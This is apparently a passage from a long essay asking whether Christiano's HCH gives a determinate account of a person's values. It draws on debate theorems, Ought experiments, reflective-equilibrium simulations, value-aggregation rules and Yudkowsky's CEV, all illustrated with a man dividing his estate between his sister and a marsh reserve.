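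Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that in a debate with d levels, Alice has a strategy that earns her an expected payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does, if she can answer all the sub-questions and her decomposition is stable throughout. They also proved that for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can limit her average payoff to about that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. Bob needs somewhat more computation than Alice, and the amount grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims at each step. His guarantee holds even when the decomposition is unstable, so Alice can't reliably win with an unstable argument for a false claim. She may also lose with an unstable argument for a true one, so she needs to find at least one stable decomposition.

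The exact definition of stability matters. An earlier version of the paper used conditional probabilities to define it, and the main theorem was wrong. The corrected version, from July 2026, defines stability as a limit on how much the verdict can change when the probability of each sub-claim, taken by itself, changes slightly.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer protocol with a stronger guarantee for the same class of problems. Alice states an answer to each sub-claim. Bob then either shows that her decomposition is too sensitive, in which case she loses, or picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each one matters. If Alice's original answer is wrong, a single run exposes her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ for every individual question, not just on average. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that bound is 1 in 64, so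 about 290 runs would expose her with 99% probability. The paper also proves that no protocol can do substantially better if its only access to human judgment is by asking questions and receiving answers.

Stability can also rule out the discursive dilemma. Suppose that on each sub-question at most a fraction ε of Hugh's copies disagree with the majority, and that the decomposition is ρ-stable when we start from the majority answers. Then at most a fraction ρε of the copies reach a conclusion different from the one the majority answers imply. If ρε is below one half, voting on the sub-questions gives the same answer as voting on the whole question.

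For A and B together, ρ is 2, so the dilemma can't arise if fewer than a quarter of copies dissent on each. In the table, a third dissent on each and two-thirds reject the conclusion, which is the most possible with that much dissent. Any two decompositions that pass this test must also give the same answer, since each agrees with most copies' verdict on the whole question.

This is probably the most useful idea from debate to apply to HCH. Hugh could look for decompositions with a low ρ, check how much his copies disagree, and treat the answer as unsettled if the product of the two is too large. But the argument assumes that each copy can judge the whole question and would accept either way of splitting it. HCH is meant for questions too big for one node, so Hugh could run the check only on small questions, or on large ones after giving his copies a summary.

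Preferring stable decompositions isn't neutral either. If Hugh believes that a good will must break none of ten promises, his argument has ρ = 10, but if he weighs many considerations and goes with the balance, ρ may be much lower. A rule that favoured stability would therefore favour the second way of thinking about morality, whatever Hugh thought of it.

The debate theorems also assume that the original question has a correct answer, and that correct answers to the sub-questions lead to it. Under these assumptions, two valid decompositions can conflict only if someone gets a sub-question wrong. If HCH defines Hugh's values, HCH itself has to supply the correct answer. Stability means that small disagreements among his copies don't affect the will, but the will could still be wrong.

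### Experiments on splitting questions

Trees of people are awkward to test. Barnes noted in the same interview that a tree with 30 nodes requires 30 different people, because nobody in one part of the tree should know what is happening in the others.

Ought (2020) ran a small test in which people judged the same 49 claims about film reviews in three ways. Some saw only the claim. Others saw it with short quotes for and against. In the most finely divided version, an expert built an argument from quotes to sub-claims to the main claim, and each participant judged one step without seeing the rest. Ought accepted a claim only if every step looked valid. With the settings tuned separately for each version, accuracy was 55% for the bare claims, 65% with quotes and 69% with sub-claims. Ought cautioned that it couldn't tell from these results whether the last two versions really differed in accuracy.

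How Ought combined the judgments mattered about as much as how it split the claims. With the same claims, arguments and individual ratings, the version with sub-claims was 67%, 59% or 55% accurate, depending on how Ought pooled the ratings and how convincing a step had to be.

Some mistakes came from the splitting itself. A quote about "slumming brats" seemed to support the false claim that a film featured high-school activists. The review as a whole made clear that the activists were adults, but that information was scattered through the text, so nobody could rebut the claim with a short quote. In another review, a whole paragraph made clear that the critic liked the film, but no single sentence in it did. Hugh's sense of what his sister needs, formed over decades, may be similarly hard to put in a message. The price of the marsh is easy to put in one, so splitting the question could favour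 the reserve for that reason alone.

More recently, *Trust but Verify* (2026) compared two ways to judge whether a language model's answers are reliable, using GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The first was to ask again and count an answer as reliable if it stayed the same. By this test 93% of answers were reliable, but they were only about 4 percentage points more accurate than the rest. The second was to have one model defend its answer as a set of sub-claims while another challenged them. Answers whose sub-claims survived without revision were 29 to 35 points more accurate than the others. This supports the idea that Hugh learns more by having a copy attack his argument than by asking the same question again. But it doesn't show how often two good decompositions of the same question disagree. The Towers of Hanoi experiment doesn't show this either, because the researchers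 always split the puzzle into single moves.

Someone could check the answers to all these tasks. Ought had experts who had read the whole review, GPQA has an answer key, and the puzzle has rules. For the will, the equivalent of Ought's expert would be a Hugh who had taken in everything. No such Hugh exists, so HCH is supposed to stand in for him.

Researchers can measure robustness to decomposition without knowing which answer is right. They could give a language model the same moral dilemma under several decompositions, run each many times, and measure how far apart the answer distributions are, on the same 100-point scale used for wording. A large gap would show that the decomposition affects the model's answer.

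## Do the starting conditions of the deliberation decide where it ends?

Even when the wording and the decomposition are fixed, each Hugh must begin work on a particular morning. Christiano's definition fixes that morning too. Hugh and his surroundings are the same at every node, so he gets each question at the start of the same two days, and only the question and the machine's replies differ.

This makes HCH determinate by stipulation, since the tree contains no gloomier Hugh who might answer differently. But someone had to choose those two days, and another day with a different mood, library or time limit might have produced a different will.

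### The same two days for every node

Suppose Hugh spent the evening before with his sister, and this adds $30,000 to what he would leave her. The evening has the same effect at every node, because every copy of Hugh wakes up the morning after it.

A shared influence like this doesn't average out. Suppose Hugh's average answer varies from morning to morning with a standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance from the average) of $30,000, and copies on the same morning vary around that morning's average by another $30,000. Averaging a hundred copies from the same morning shrinks the variation between copies to $3,000 but leaves the variation between mornings at $30,000. If each copy had woken on a different morning, both would have shrunk, and the average would vary by only about $4,200. Majority voting can be worse than averaging, since it can turn a slight shared leaning into a near-certain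 answer.

The definition could instead give each node a random morning from Hugh's life. Someone would then have to choose the range of dates, and a range that begins before his sister needed care would probably favour the reserve more than one that begins afterwards.

Hugh's surroundings matter in the same way. Christiano lets him consult friends and run experiments as well as use the machine. If the agent selling the marsh is away for those two days and doesn't answer the phone, even a billion Hughs can't find out the price. Hugh can work around this gap by writing "if the marsh costs less than $200,000, buy it". It is harder to write a clause that allows for a book he hasn't read or a mood he doesn't know he is in.

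Christiano hoped that above some level of ability the starting point would matter much less. He granted that a four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction, and that his own considered judgment would be unreasonable if he had only a few seconds per question. But an adult with a few days knows to ask "How should I approach this question?" and has time to use the reply. This is plausible for chess, because the rules determine the result and a careful adult can work through every position whether he is cheerful or sad. But if HCH defines Hugh's values, there is no independent result to lead a cheerful Hugh and a sad Hugh to the same will.

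### The order in which Hugh learns things

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that learning everything relevant would be enough to make the two agree. He thinks two copies of a person might end up with very different values even if both eventually learned every fact, read every novel and had every experience, but in different orders.

Ordinary lives often go this way. In one of his examples, a person meets Suzy, who admires the Stoics. The person follows her to Delaware for her medical training, starts reading Seneca and makes libertarian friends. In another, a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist who reads it early will probably be an egoist when reading everything else.

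More information may not remove this dependence on starting conditions. If facts alone don't determine what a person should want for its own sake, then someone who knows all the facts still has to settle their conflicting desires. Skipping the process and asking what "the fully informed Hugh" would want doesn't help either, because many different fully informed Hughs might fit that description.

Carlsmith thinks that even a person's own choice of how to reflect may depend on accidents. He imagines Bob, who sets up a "moral parliament" in which representatives of different moral views debate and vote. The rules Bob picks might depend on the weather, what he had for breakfast, or the order in which he had read certain books. If someone asks Bob which of these situations best represents how he wants to work out his values, his answer may depend on the same accidents. Asking an idealized Bob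 isn't much better, because he will easily approve of the procedure that gave him his current values, and brainwashing could pass that test.

In HCH, the top Hugh chooses a procedure by asking a copy how to approach the question. The effect of a bad wording could shrink as Hugh asks how to ask the question, but a different breakfast changes Hugh at every level, so we can't expect its effect to shrink in the same way.

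Carlsmith offers these as possibilities, without measurements, and allows that reflection may converge anyway. HCH also limits one source of path dependence. Each node starts as present-day Hugh, so the order in which he considers things can matter only within a node's two days and through the messages it receives.

### When does reflection stop?

If reflection can lead to several places, it matters what makes it stop. Armstrong warns about "local" stopping rules, which ignore where a process began, and illustrates the danger with a game in *Values determined by "stopping" properties*.

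Two players each name a number from 0 to 1,000,000. Both start at 1,000,000 and take turns changing their numbers until neither wants to change again. The result Armstrong describes follows if both players receive the lower number in euros and whoever named it gets two euros extra. His wording suggests instead that the player with the higher number receives that number in euros, but then that player would go back up to 1,000,000.

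At the start, each player would receive €1,000,000. The first player drops to 999,999, which gives him €1,000,001 and his opponent €999,999. The opponent then drops to 999,998 and gets €1,000,000, one euro more than before. Every move after the first gains the mover one euro and costs the other player three. After a million moves, one player is at 0 and receives €2, while the other is at 1 and receives nothing. Neither can gain by moving again, so they stop.

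If they had started at a billion, they would have stopped in the same place, so there is no limit to how much such a process can lose. The problem here is that the end hardly depends on the start. A process like this could produce the same will for Hugh whichever morning he began, and it could still be a will he would hate.

The equation J = R[J] resembles a local stopping rule because it holds whenever consulting the machine no longer changes Hugh's answers, whatever they are. That is how the virus could satisfy it. But R includes Hugh as he is today, so if he would refuse to write "nothing for my sister" no matter what the machine told him, no machine that gives that answer can satisfy the equation. The players in the game never compare their position with where they began, but Hugh could if each message carried his first answer along with the latest one.

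Armstrong's penalty for straying too far from the person's present values works similarly. He also suggests preventing any agent inside the process from steering it, though he says this only replaces targeted drift with a random walk. He is more doubtful about rules such as "no coercion", because someone would have to define coercion, and a rule that makes conversation between people safe might not make conversation with a powerful AI safe.

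Readers raised several objections to the penalty. One argued that a distant outcome isn't necessarily bad. He cares a great deal about preventing intense suffering, but wouldn't mind if his descendants replaced nature, literature and democracy with something incomprehensible, as long as they were happy and didn't suffer much. Under a penalty on total distance, that change would count as a large loss.

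It is also unclear how to measure the distance. One formula from the discussion is

d(U, V) = E_U(U) − E_V(U),

where U and V are two sets of values, each written as a scoring rule, and E_W(U) is the score that U gives, on average, to what happens when an agent pursues W. If Hugh's present values give 100 points to the will he would write now and 85 to the one he would write after reflection, the distance is 15. But the formula needs a precise U for present-day Hugh, and if he had one, he would hardly need HCH to define his values. Armstrong's answer is that we can recognise some values as very distant without a formula, such as wanting to turn everything into paperclips. This would rule out absurd wills, but it wouldn't help to choose between $450,000 and $500,000 for the sister.

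Another reader pointed out that many people would want to reach the moral truth even if it were far from what they now believe. A penalty for distance would hold back a Hugh who started out prejudiced. Armstrong replied that a good destination should already look tolerable to us today. But a prejudiced Hugh might not see it that way, so the penalty would protect his bad starting values as well as his good ones.

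Mistakes make the problem worse. In *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, Armstrong notes that a person trying to balance two values can make his task much easier by dropping one, and that a dropped value is unlikely to return. Suppose that in each round of reflection Hugh has a 1% chance of dropping one of his two values, and is equally likely to drop his sister or the reserve. After 100 rounds, he has a 63% chance of having dropped one. Two Hughs who began identically and reflected separately would then have about a 20% chance of having dropped opposite values. After 500 rounds, the chance that they have dropped opposite values is 49%.

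One reader suggested forbidding any change that makes a morality simpler. Another countered that a person who stops applying different moral rules to different races has a simpler morality, and most people would call that progress. HCH offers some protection, because each new Hugh begins with both values intact. But if a summary leaves out the reserve, the Hugh who reads it may not know there was anything to balance.

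### Simulations of reflective equilibrium

Christiano calls a fixed point a "reflective equilibrium". In philosophy, the term usually means the state a person reaches by revising particular judgments and general principles in light of each other until they fit together. The idea goes back to Nelson Goodman and John Rawls. Critics have long objected that people who begin with different judgments will reach different equilibria, but the method was too vague for anyone to check this.

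Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned it into a computer model. A simulated person has commitments C, which are sentences he accepts, and a theory T, which is a consistent set of principles. Some sentences imply or contradict others. If he began with commitments C₀, his present state scores

Z = α_A · A(C, T) + α_S · S(T) + α_F · F(C, C₀).

A is higher when the theory's implications match his commitments, S when a few principles imply many sentences, and F when he has kept more of his original commitments. The weights α add up to 1. He chooses the theory that scores best with his commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats until neither changes. Beisbart and colleagues prove that he always stops, since his score never falls and there are finitely many states.

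We can turn one of their abstract examples into Hugh's will. He starts with five judgments and considers two principles, which contradict each other.

| Hugh's judgment | "Family comes first" | "Do the most lasting good" |
|---|---|---|
| My sister should have our parents' letters | implies it | neither |
| Her care should have full funding | implies it | contradicts it |
| My old club should get nothing | implies it | implies it |
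| The reserve should get something | contradicts it | implies it |
| The reserve should have my field notes | neither | implies it |

The five judgments are consistent, since leaving $450,000 for care and $150,000 for the reserve respects both the second and the fourth. But neither principle covers all five, and the two do equally well, so the program chooses at random between two best outcomes. In the run that Beisbart and colleagues describe in detail, the program selects the equivalent of "Do the most lasting good" after a few steps. Hugh now rejects full funding for his sister's care and has no view about the letters.

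If he had started out thinking that the reserve should get nothing, that would have broken the tie and "Family comes first" would have won. By symmetry, the other principle would have won if he had started out against full funding for her care. Visiting his sister or the reserve the day before could easily change one judgment like this. The result also depends on the weights, which favoured simple theories (α_S was 0.55). With α_S close to zero, the best outcome would keep all five judgments.

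In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) tested how common such splits are by running the model on 13,000 random networks of arguments about seven sentences, with two random starting points in each. He counted only "full" equilibria, in which the score is the highest possible and the theory implies exactly what the person accepts. Of the 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and 10,440 of those (77%) led to only one. The other 3,181 could lead to several, depending on how the program broke ties.

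Different starting points led to the same end much less often. In 2,444 networks, each of the two starting points led to exactly one full equilibrium, but they led to the same one in only 648 of these networks (27%).

Reflection still brought people closer together, raising the share of pairs with compatible commitments from 7% to 31%. Freivogel also tried every possible starting point in 30 networks. A median of 870 starting points per network reached a full equilibrium, and the median number of different endpoints was 22. Yet in all 30 networks, a person could end up accepting any given sentence from one starting point and rejecting it from another.

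These starting points were random, whereas Hugh on Monday and Hugh on Thursday agree about nearly everything. Freivogel found that more similar starts tended to lead to more similar ends, so deliberations Hugh began on two different mornings would probably agree more than 27% of the time. But a real moral view has far more than seven sentences, and Freivogel expects the extra sentences to produce more ties and more possible ends.

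Agreement depended on what the simulated people cared about. With a weight of 0.55 on simplicity and 0.10 on keeping the original judgments, pairs reached the same end 34% of the time, and the median number of ends was 16. With 0.10 on simplicity and 0.44 on the original judgments, they did so 15% of the time, and the median was 55. A Hugh who wants a tidy theory is therefore more likely to reach the same end when he starts on different mornings, but he may get there by dropping something he cared about, as Armstrong feared.

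Even people with the same starting point can diverge. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) simulates people who consider cases one at a time. Each case is a string of yes-or-no features, and a principle consists of a central case and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. When an intuition conflicts with the principle, the person can suppress the intuition, postpone the case, change the central case or change the limit.

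For example, suppose the central case is YYYN and the limit is one difference. The person meets NYYY and feels that he should accept it, but it differs from the central case in two places. He can cover it by moving the central case to either YYYY or NYYN. If he then meets YYNY and has no intuition about it, he accepts it if he moved the central case to YYYY and rejects it if he moved it to NYYN.

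Baumgaertner and Lassiter built the model so that each person would reach their own equilibrium. A group still had great difficulty converging on a small number of equilibria, and people could diverge even when they shared intuitions, initial principles and ways of revising them. The model exaggerates the problem in one respect, because nobody in it ever reopens a decided case, while Hugh can if something reminds him to.

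### Judgments that survive every counter-argument

Instead of choosing a starting point, one could count only those judgments that Hugh would stand by from any of them. Cailloux and Meinard (2018), in *A formal framework for deliberated judgment*, make this precise. They use "perspective" for everything that determines how a person would react to an argument at a given moment, including his mood and the other arguments he has in mind. One argument trumps another, in a given perspective, if he thinks it makes the other ineffective. They then define three terms:

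- **Decisive:** an argument is decisive if no argument trumps it in any perspective.
- **Justifiable:** a proposition is justifiable if a decisive argument supports it.
- **Untenable:** a proposition is untenable if every argument for it meets a decisive argument that trumps it in every perspective.

A person's deliberated judgment consists of all the propositions that are justifiable for him, including any he doesn't yet believe because he hasn't heard the decisive argument.

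Suppose "My sister can't live safely without care" persuades Hugh to pay for some care, and nothing would make him set that argument aside on any morning. Then "She should get some care" is justifiable. But he is also deciding whether to give the last $50,000 to the reserve. "The birds will leave if I don't buy the marsh" persuades him after a walk there, but "She has had a hard enough life" trumps it after a visit to his sister. If every argument for giving the reserve this money fails on some mornings, and no decisive argument defeats them all on every morning, the proposal is neither justifiable nor untenable.

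Two incompatible propositions can also both be justifiable. Cailloux and Meinard give the example of two equally credible weather forecasts, one of rain and one of no rain, when the person has no other evidence. They call a situation "clear-cut" if every proposition is either justifiable or untenable, so this case is clear-cut even though it has two answers. The will has a single settled answer only if one division of the money is justifiable and all its rivals are untenable.

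Cailloux and Meinard prove that a situation is clear-cut under four conditions. Whenever a decisive argument defeats an objection, the person must accept a version of his original argument that answers the objection in advance. No argument can have infinitely many counter-arguments. Chains of counter-arguments can't loop or go on forever. The person may waver over whether one argument trumps another only if a further argument trumps the first.

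They call these conditions "heroic" and prove a version that imposes weaker conditions on a smaller set of arguments that covers the topic. But the condition on wavering rules out changes of mind that come from mood alone, so the theorem assumes away much of the problem with Hugh's mornings. They suggest that the person could promise not to let his mood decide, but Hugh might break that promise without noticing.

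Cailloux's later slides, *Falsifiability of theories of deliberated preferences* (2023), give a simpler definition that deals directly with order. An argument is decisive for an option if the person chooses that option whenever the argument is among the last two he has heard. Two decisive arguments can't favour different options, because he would have to choose both options after hearing one argument straight after the other. If he chooses one option after hearing argument a₁ and then a₂, but the other option when the order is reversed, neither argument is decisive. If no other argument is decisive either, he has no deliberated preference.

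Cailloux points out that researchers can't test both orders on the same person, since nobody can unhear an argument. They could, however, test each order on a different copy of Hugh. Ten arguments have 3,628,800 possible orders, and a tree of a billion Hughs could test them all. This could reveal which parts of the will depend on the order of those ten arguments, but not which parts depend on the day, because every copy would hear the arguments in the same two days.

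## Can a distribution of answers stand in for a single one?

If the will depends on the morning Hugh starts, the wording he reads and the sub-question he asks first, HCH could return a list of possible wills, with a probability for each, instead of a single will. Such a list can be definite, but Hugh still has to settle on one will, and how he should use the list to do that depends on where its probabilities come from.

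### Not knowing and not having decided

Suppose HCH assigns a 60% probability to a year's care costing $30,000 and 40% to its costing $40,000. The care home charges one price, so these percentages express ignorance, which a phone call to the home would resolve. Now suppose that 60% of HCH runs output that the reserve should get something and 40% output that it should get nothing. Knowing every detail of every run would not change that split. It describes how Hugh's deliberations turn out, and there may be no settled answer to the question.

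The two kinds of distribution look the same when written down, and a poor predictor of Hugh could mix them together. One way to separate them is to ask what would narrow the spread. The spread is at least partly due to ignorance if more information would narrow it, but not if only a decision would.

Hugh ought to write one will, but it doesn't follow that one will already fits his values best. *The precision fallacy* (Thoma 2026) criticises a similar inference in economics. When people choose inconsistently, some economists measure their welfare by the consistent preferences they would have if they were rational. Thoma grants that rationality requires precise preferences, but points out that a person may have several equally good ways of making hers precise. For example, someone choosing between a small flat near work and a large one near the countryside may have no attitude that settles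 how much commuting an extra room is worth to her. Until she decides, it may be indeterminate which flat is better for her.

Calling Hugh indifferent between leaving the reserve $100,000 and leaving it $150,000 doesn't help, because adding a small bonus to one of the wills would settle the choice if he were indifferent but not if he were torn. Thoma makes the same point about choosing between flats. As one flat gets larger, it must at some point become the better choice, but the person's attitudes need not determine where that point is.

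### Who chooses the weights?

Once someone has fixed the set-up, including whether each node gets fresh random draws, the probability of each answer follows from what Hugh would do. But nothing about Hugh determines the probability of each set-up, such as whether he reads "How much should my sister get?" or "How much should the reserve get?" To combine answers from different set-ups, someone has to decide how much weight to give each wording, decomposition and starting condition.

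Suppose the sister gets 70% of the estate on average under one wording and 50% under another. Weighting the two wordings equally gives her an average share of 60%, but equal weights are no more neutral here than in a poll of many wordings, because adding a paraphrase of either wording would change the average.

We could instead weight each wording by how often Hugh would meet it in real life. But if most solicitors' forms happen to ask about relatives before charities, his values would then depend partly on the habits of people who design forms.

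Another option is to allow a range of weights. *Should you go with your best guess?* argues that a precise degree of belief can be too arbitrary, and that an indeterminate one may be more reasonable. We can treat weights over wordings the same way, although they aren't beliefs. If any weight from 30% to 70% on the first wording is acceptable, the sister's average share lies between 56% and 64%. Reporting that range is more honest than reporting "60%", though someone still has to choose the 30% and 70% limits.

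### Where the spread comes from

With the weights in place, we can work out how much each source contributes to the spread. Let X be the sister's share and S the set-up. Then

Var(X) = E[Var(X | S)] + Var(E[X | S]).

The first term is the average variance within a set-up, which comes from chance. The second is the variance of the set-ups' averages.

If the two wordings with averages of 70 and 50 have equal weight and the standard deviation within each is 5, the variance from chance is 5², or 25. Each wording's average is 10 points from the overall average of 60, so the variance from wording is 10², or 100. Wording therefore accounts for 80% of the total variance of 125.

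That 80% depends on both Hugh and the weights. If the first wording had a weight of 90% and the second 10%, wording would account for only 36 of a total variance of 61, or 59%, although Hugh would respond to each wording exactly as before.

With several sources, it isn't enough to vary one at a time. Suppose there are two wordings and two decompositions, and the sister's average share is as follows:

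| | Start with care costs | Start with what he owes her |
|---|---|---|
| "How much should my sister get?" | 70% | 50% |
| "How much should the reserve get?" | 50% | 70% |

Changing the wording moves her share by 20 points under either decomposition, but in opposite directions. Both wordings therefore average 60%, as do both decompositions, and the averages don't show the effect. All the variance between set-ups comes from the interaction between wording and decomposition. Someone who tested the wordings under only one decomposition would find a large effect and might wrongly conclude that it always goes in the same direction.

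Hugh can use this calculation to see what might help. As with his mornings, more copies reduce only the part of the spread that comes from chance. If most of the spread comes from the difference between two wordings he considers equivalent, he has a reason to distrust both averages, but not yet a reason to prefer either.

### From many answers to one will

Suppose someone has chosen the weights and asks HCH outright what Hugh values. Three sets of values come back. In 55% of runs he puts his sister's security first (v₁), in 35% he puts the marsh first (v₂), and in 10% he mainly wants to let neither of them down (v₃). He is considering three wills. A leaves everything to his sister, B leaves $150,000 to the reserve, and C leaves the reserve the full $200,000 for the marsh, so that her care falls $50,000 short. The wills score as follows:

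| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ (55%) | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| v₂ (35%) | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| v₃ (10%) | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Weighted average | 5.5 | 7.45 | 3.7 |

The simplest rule is to run HCH once and do whatever it recommends. This gives A a 55% chance, C 35% and B 10%. The rule doesn't require comparing one set of scores with another, and even the least common values have some chance of determining the outcome. But suppose there were three Hughs, each with one of the three sets of values. A single run would give them expected scores of 6.3, 4.2 and 1.3, while B would give them 8, 7 and 6, so all three would prefer getting B for certain.

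Choosing the most common verdict gives A. Voting inside the tree tends to do the same, since it turns a modest lead into near-certainty before anyone sees the distribution. This rule ignores how much better or worse one option is than the other. A is only slightly better than B by v₁, and much worse by v₂ and v₃. Similar wills can also split the vote, as they did when Hugh's copies voted on whole wills.

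Averaging the scores gives B, whereas averaging the wills themselves would leave the reserve $85,000, an amount no run recommended. If a sum that small would do nothing to save the marsh, it may be a poor choice by all three sets of values.

One could also require a will to be acceptable in every run, meaning that it always scores at least some minimum. Only B passes if the minimum is above 0 and no higher than 6, and no will passes if the minimum is higher. The weights don't affect the result, so values that appeared in one run in a thousand could rule out every will. A stricter unanimity rule would rank one will above another only if the first scored higher in every run. None of the three wills scores higher than another under all of v₁, v₂ and v₃, so this rule doesn't help Hugh choose.

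Finally, the three Hughs could bargain. In a weighted version of the solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed, they choose the will with the largest value of

g₁^0.55 × g₂^0.35 × g₃^0.10,

where each g is how much one of them gains compared with having no agreement. If they would all score 0 without an agreement, they choose B, because A and C each leave somebody with no gain. But suppose the law would give everything to his sister if Hugh left no will. The Hugh who holds v₁ then gets his favourite outcome by refusing to agree, and the result is A. Bargaining therefore requires someone to decide what happens if the talks fail, and in a thought experiment nothing settles that.

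Multiplying all of v₂'s scores by ten gives A, B and C scores of 0, 70 and 100. These scores still describe the same preferences, including how the gap between A and B compares with the gap between B and C. But the average for B is now 29.5 and for C 35.2.

| Rule | Original scores | v₂ multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|
| One random draw | A 55%, B 10%, C 35% | A 55%, B 10%, C 35% |
| Most common verdict | A | A |
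| Highest average score | B | C |
| At least 5 in every run | B | B |
| Bargaining from zero | B | B |

Bargaining from zero still picks the same will after this change, because the multiplication raises every will's result by the same factor. The minimum also picks the same will, but only because of the particular numbers here. If we divided v₂'s scores by ten instead, B would score 0.7 under the minimum and lose.

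### Putting the scores on a common scale

Averaging seems the best way to account for both how common some values are and how much is at stake, but it requires the scores to share a unit. Philosophers meet the same problem when someone is unsure which moral theory is right, and economists meet it when they add up the welfare of different people. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) look for a shared unit in the pattern of the scores. Their guiding idea is "equal say", which means that theories in which a person has equal confidence should have equal influence on what she does.

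An obvious method, giving every theory the same distance between its best and worst options, can let a theory that a person thinks is very unlikely decide what she should do. In the paper's example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives the other 1% to a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong and nearly every option falls into one of two classes, permissible or forbidden. Once the ranges are equal, a single lie is as bad according to the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are according to the utilitarian one. Sophie therefore must not lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, even though she is almost sure that she should.

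Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively prefer to equalize the variance of the scores. One of their arguments measures a theory's influence by its distance from a theory that ranks all options equally, and so has no influence on any choice. With ordinary straight-line distance, this is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's scores. Other distance measures support different methods, including equalizing their ranges. Another argument treats influence like voting power. It requires that a tiny increase in confidence in a theory improve the expected outcome, as that theory measures it, by the same amount for every theory. Only variance normalization meets this condition.

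For Hugh, we divide each set of scores by its standard deviation, which is 4.32 for v₁, 4.19 for v₂ and 2.49 for v₃. The weighted averages become 1.27 for A, 1.84 for B and 0.92 for C, so B wins. Multiplying v₂ by ten beforehand no longer affects the result, because its standard deviation also grows tenfold.

But the result depends on which options we include. Suppose someone else buys the marsh, so C is no longer available. With only A and B, normalization makes the gap between them the same size for all three sets of values. The 55% favoring A then outweigh the 45% favoring B, and A wins. Hugh has switched from B to A because he lost an option he wasn't going to choose. Equal ranges give the same reversal.

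In *Intertheoretic utility comparison* (2018), Armstrong describes his work with the same three philosophers and notes that no reasonable method of this kind avoids such reversals. He also points out that listing the same option twice affects variance normalization, though not the method of equal ranges. If Hugh's list contains a hundred trivially different versions each of A and B, and one of C, variance normalization again favours A. Armstrong worries that irrelevant details, such as the colour of the ink in a proposal, could change the scale in this way.

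Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply to part of this by normalizing once, over all the decisions a person might face, instead of separately for each decision. The loss of the marsh then wouldn't change the scale. This also allows a decision to matter more by one theory than by another, and avoids cyclical preferences. But to combine his three sets of values, Hugh would need a weight for every option he could ever have. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the person's prior probabilities, the ones she would start with before any evidence, as these weights, and admit that the method would be hard to apply in practice.

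### Spread and muddle

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) was an early attempt to act on a whole range of outcomes. It concerns what humankind would collectively want after reflection, but Yudkowsky defines his measures for a single person.

"Spread" is how unpredictable or random a person's extrapolated wishes are, such as a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when you wouldn't want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't. Hugh has spread if his runs divide between two wills, and he is muddled if he would regret leaving the reserve nothing but would also regret leaving it anything. Either problem can occur without the other, and averaging over runs doesn't remove a muddle that is the same in every run.

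Where people's future wishes are unpredictable, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open rather than always act on a best guess. It should need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If our distant future selves had an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, that might not justify urging people to eat cheesecake, but it probably would justify stopping them from destroying it all. When spread and muddle are too great, the AI should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down safely. The later *Arbital* article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* puts the requirement for agreement more simply: the AI should act to the extent that most people's extrapolated wishes would predictably coincide.

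In the example of the three wills, giving objections more weight than recommendations would probably favour B, since A and C each score zero by at least one set of values. Leaving options open is harder to apply. Hugh could leave $450,000 for his sister's care and put the other $150,000 in trust, to go to her or to the reserve once her needs are clearer. This is sensible if the spread of answers comes from not knowing how long she will live. If it comes from Hugh's never having decided what he owes her, waiting won't reveal anything, and Hugh will be dead by the time the trustee has to choose. Waiting also carries a risk, because someone may drain the marsh in the meantime.

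The definition of spread doesn't distinguish between these cases. The 30% chance of wanting a banana may come from quantum randomness, facts that nobody knows or a computation too long to carry out. Yudkowsky recognised that some cases might have no definite answer even in principle, and he called the measures ad hoc. The measures are useful as warnings against acting confidently on a spread of answers, but Hugh would still need to know which kind of spread he has.

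### Can HCH choose the rule?

Since HCH is supposed to capture Hugh's judgment, we could ask it how to combine its own answers. Suppose 50% of runs recommend the highest average score, 30% the most common verdict and 20% a minimum score of 5. The first and last rules both select B, and together they have the support of 70% of runs. Hugh can then be fairly comfortable with B without deciding which rule is best.

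This doesn't always work. Suppose the runs disagree about rules as they did about wills. Let A now stand for "follow the most common verdict", B for "choose the highest average score" and C for "draw one at random", with the same probabilities and scores as before. A is the most common verdict and B has the highest average score, so each of these two rules selects itself. Each would therefore pass the test of being the rule that Hugh's HCH selects, provided we used that same rule to read the result.

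Yudkowsky planned a similar step for humankind, using a starting procedure to work out what procedure people would want in its place. He accepted that the starting procedure has to be well defined already and good enough to answer very complex questions. Different starting points might converge, or each might lead to a different procedure that endorses itself. He would accept several such endpoints if people could live well under all of them. He also noticed that a rule can entrench itself, since people who have to compromise on every change also have to compromise on how to remove that requirement.

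He would allow a limited search for a procedure that gives a coherent answer, for example by trying two orders of evaluation, as long as the search stops once it finds something satisfactory and someone checks the result. If it finds nothing coherent, the process should fail instead of forcing an answer. These limits guard against trying rule after rule until one gives the will that somebody wanted. They seem sensible for HCH too, although a process that fails leaves Hugh without a will.

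A commenter on Armstrong's essay suggested giving each set of values some of the resources now and leaving the rest for a wiser process to divide once people better understood how to combine values. Hugh could similarly divide part of the estate today and leave the rest to a later run of HCH. He would still need a rule for the first division and a reason to expect the later run to give more consistent answers than this one.

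Hugh, rather than the procedure's designer, could also choose the rule before HCH begins and write it into the instructions that every node receives. But he would have to choose it without HCH's help, so at least one judgment that shapes the will would be no more enlightened than he is today.

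## Does indeterminacy defeat HCH as a definition of values?

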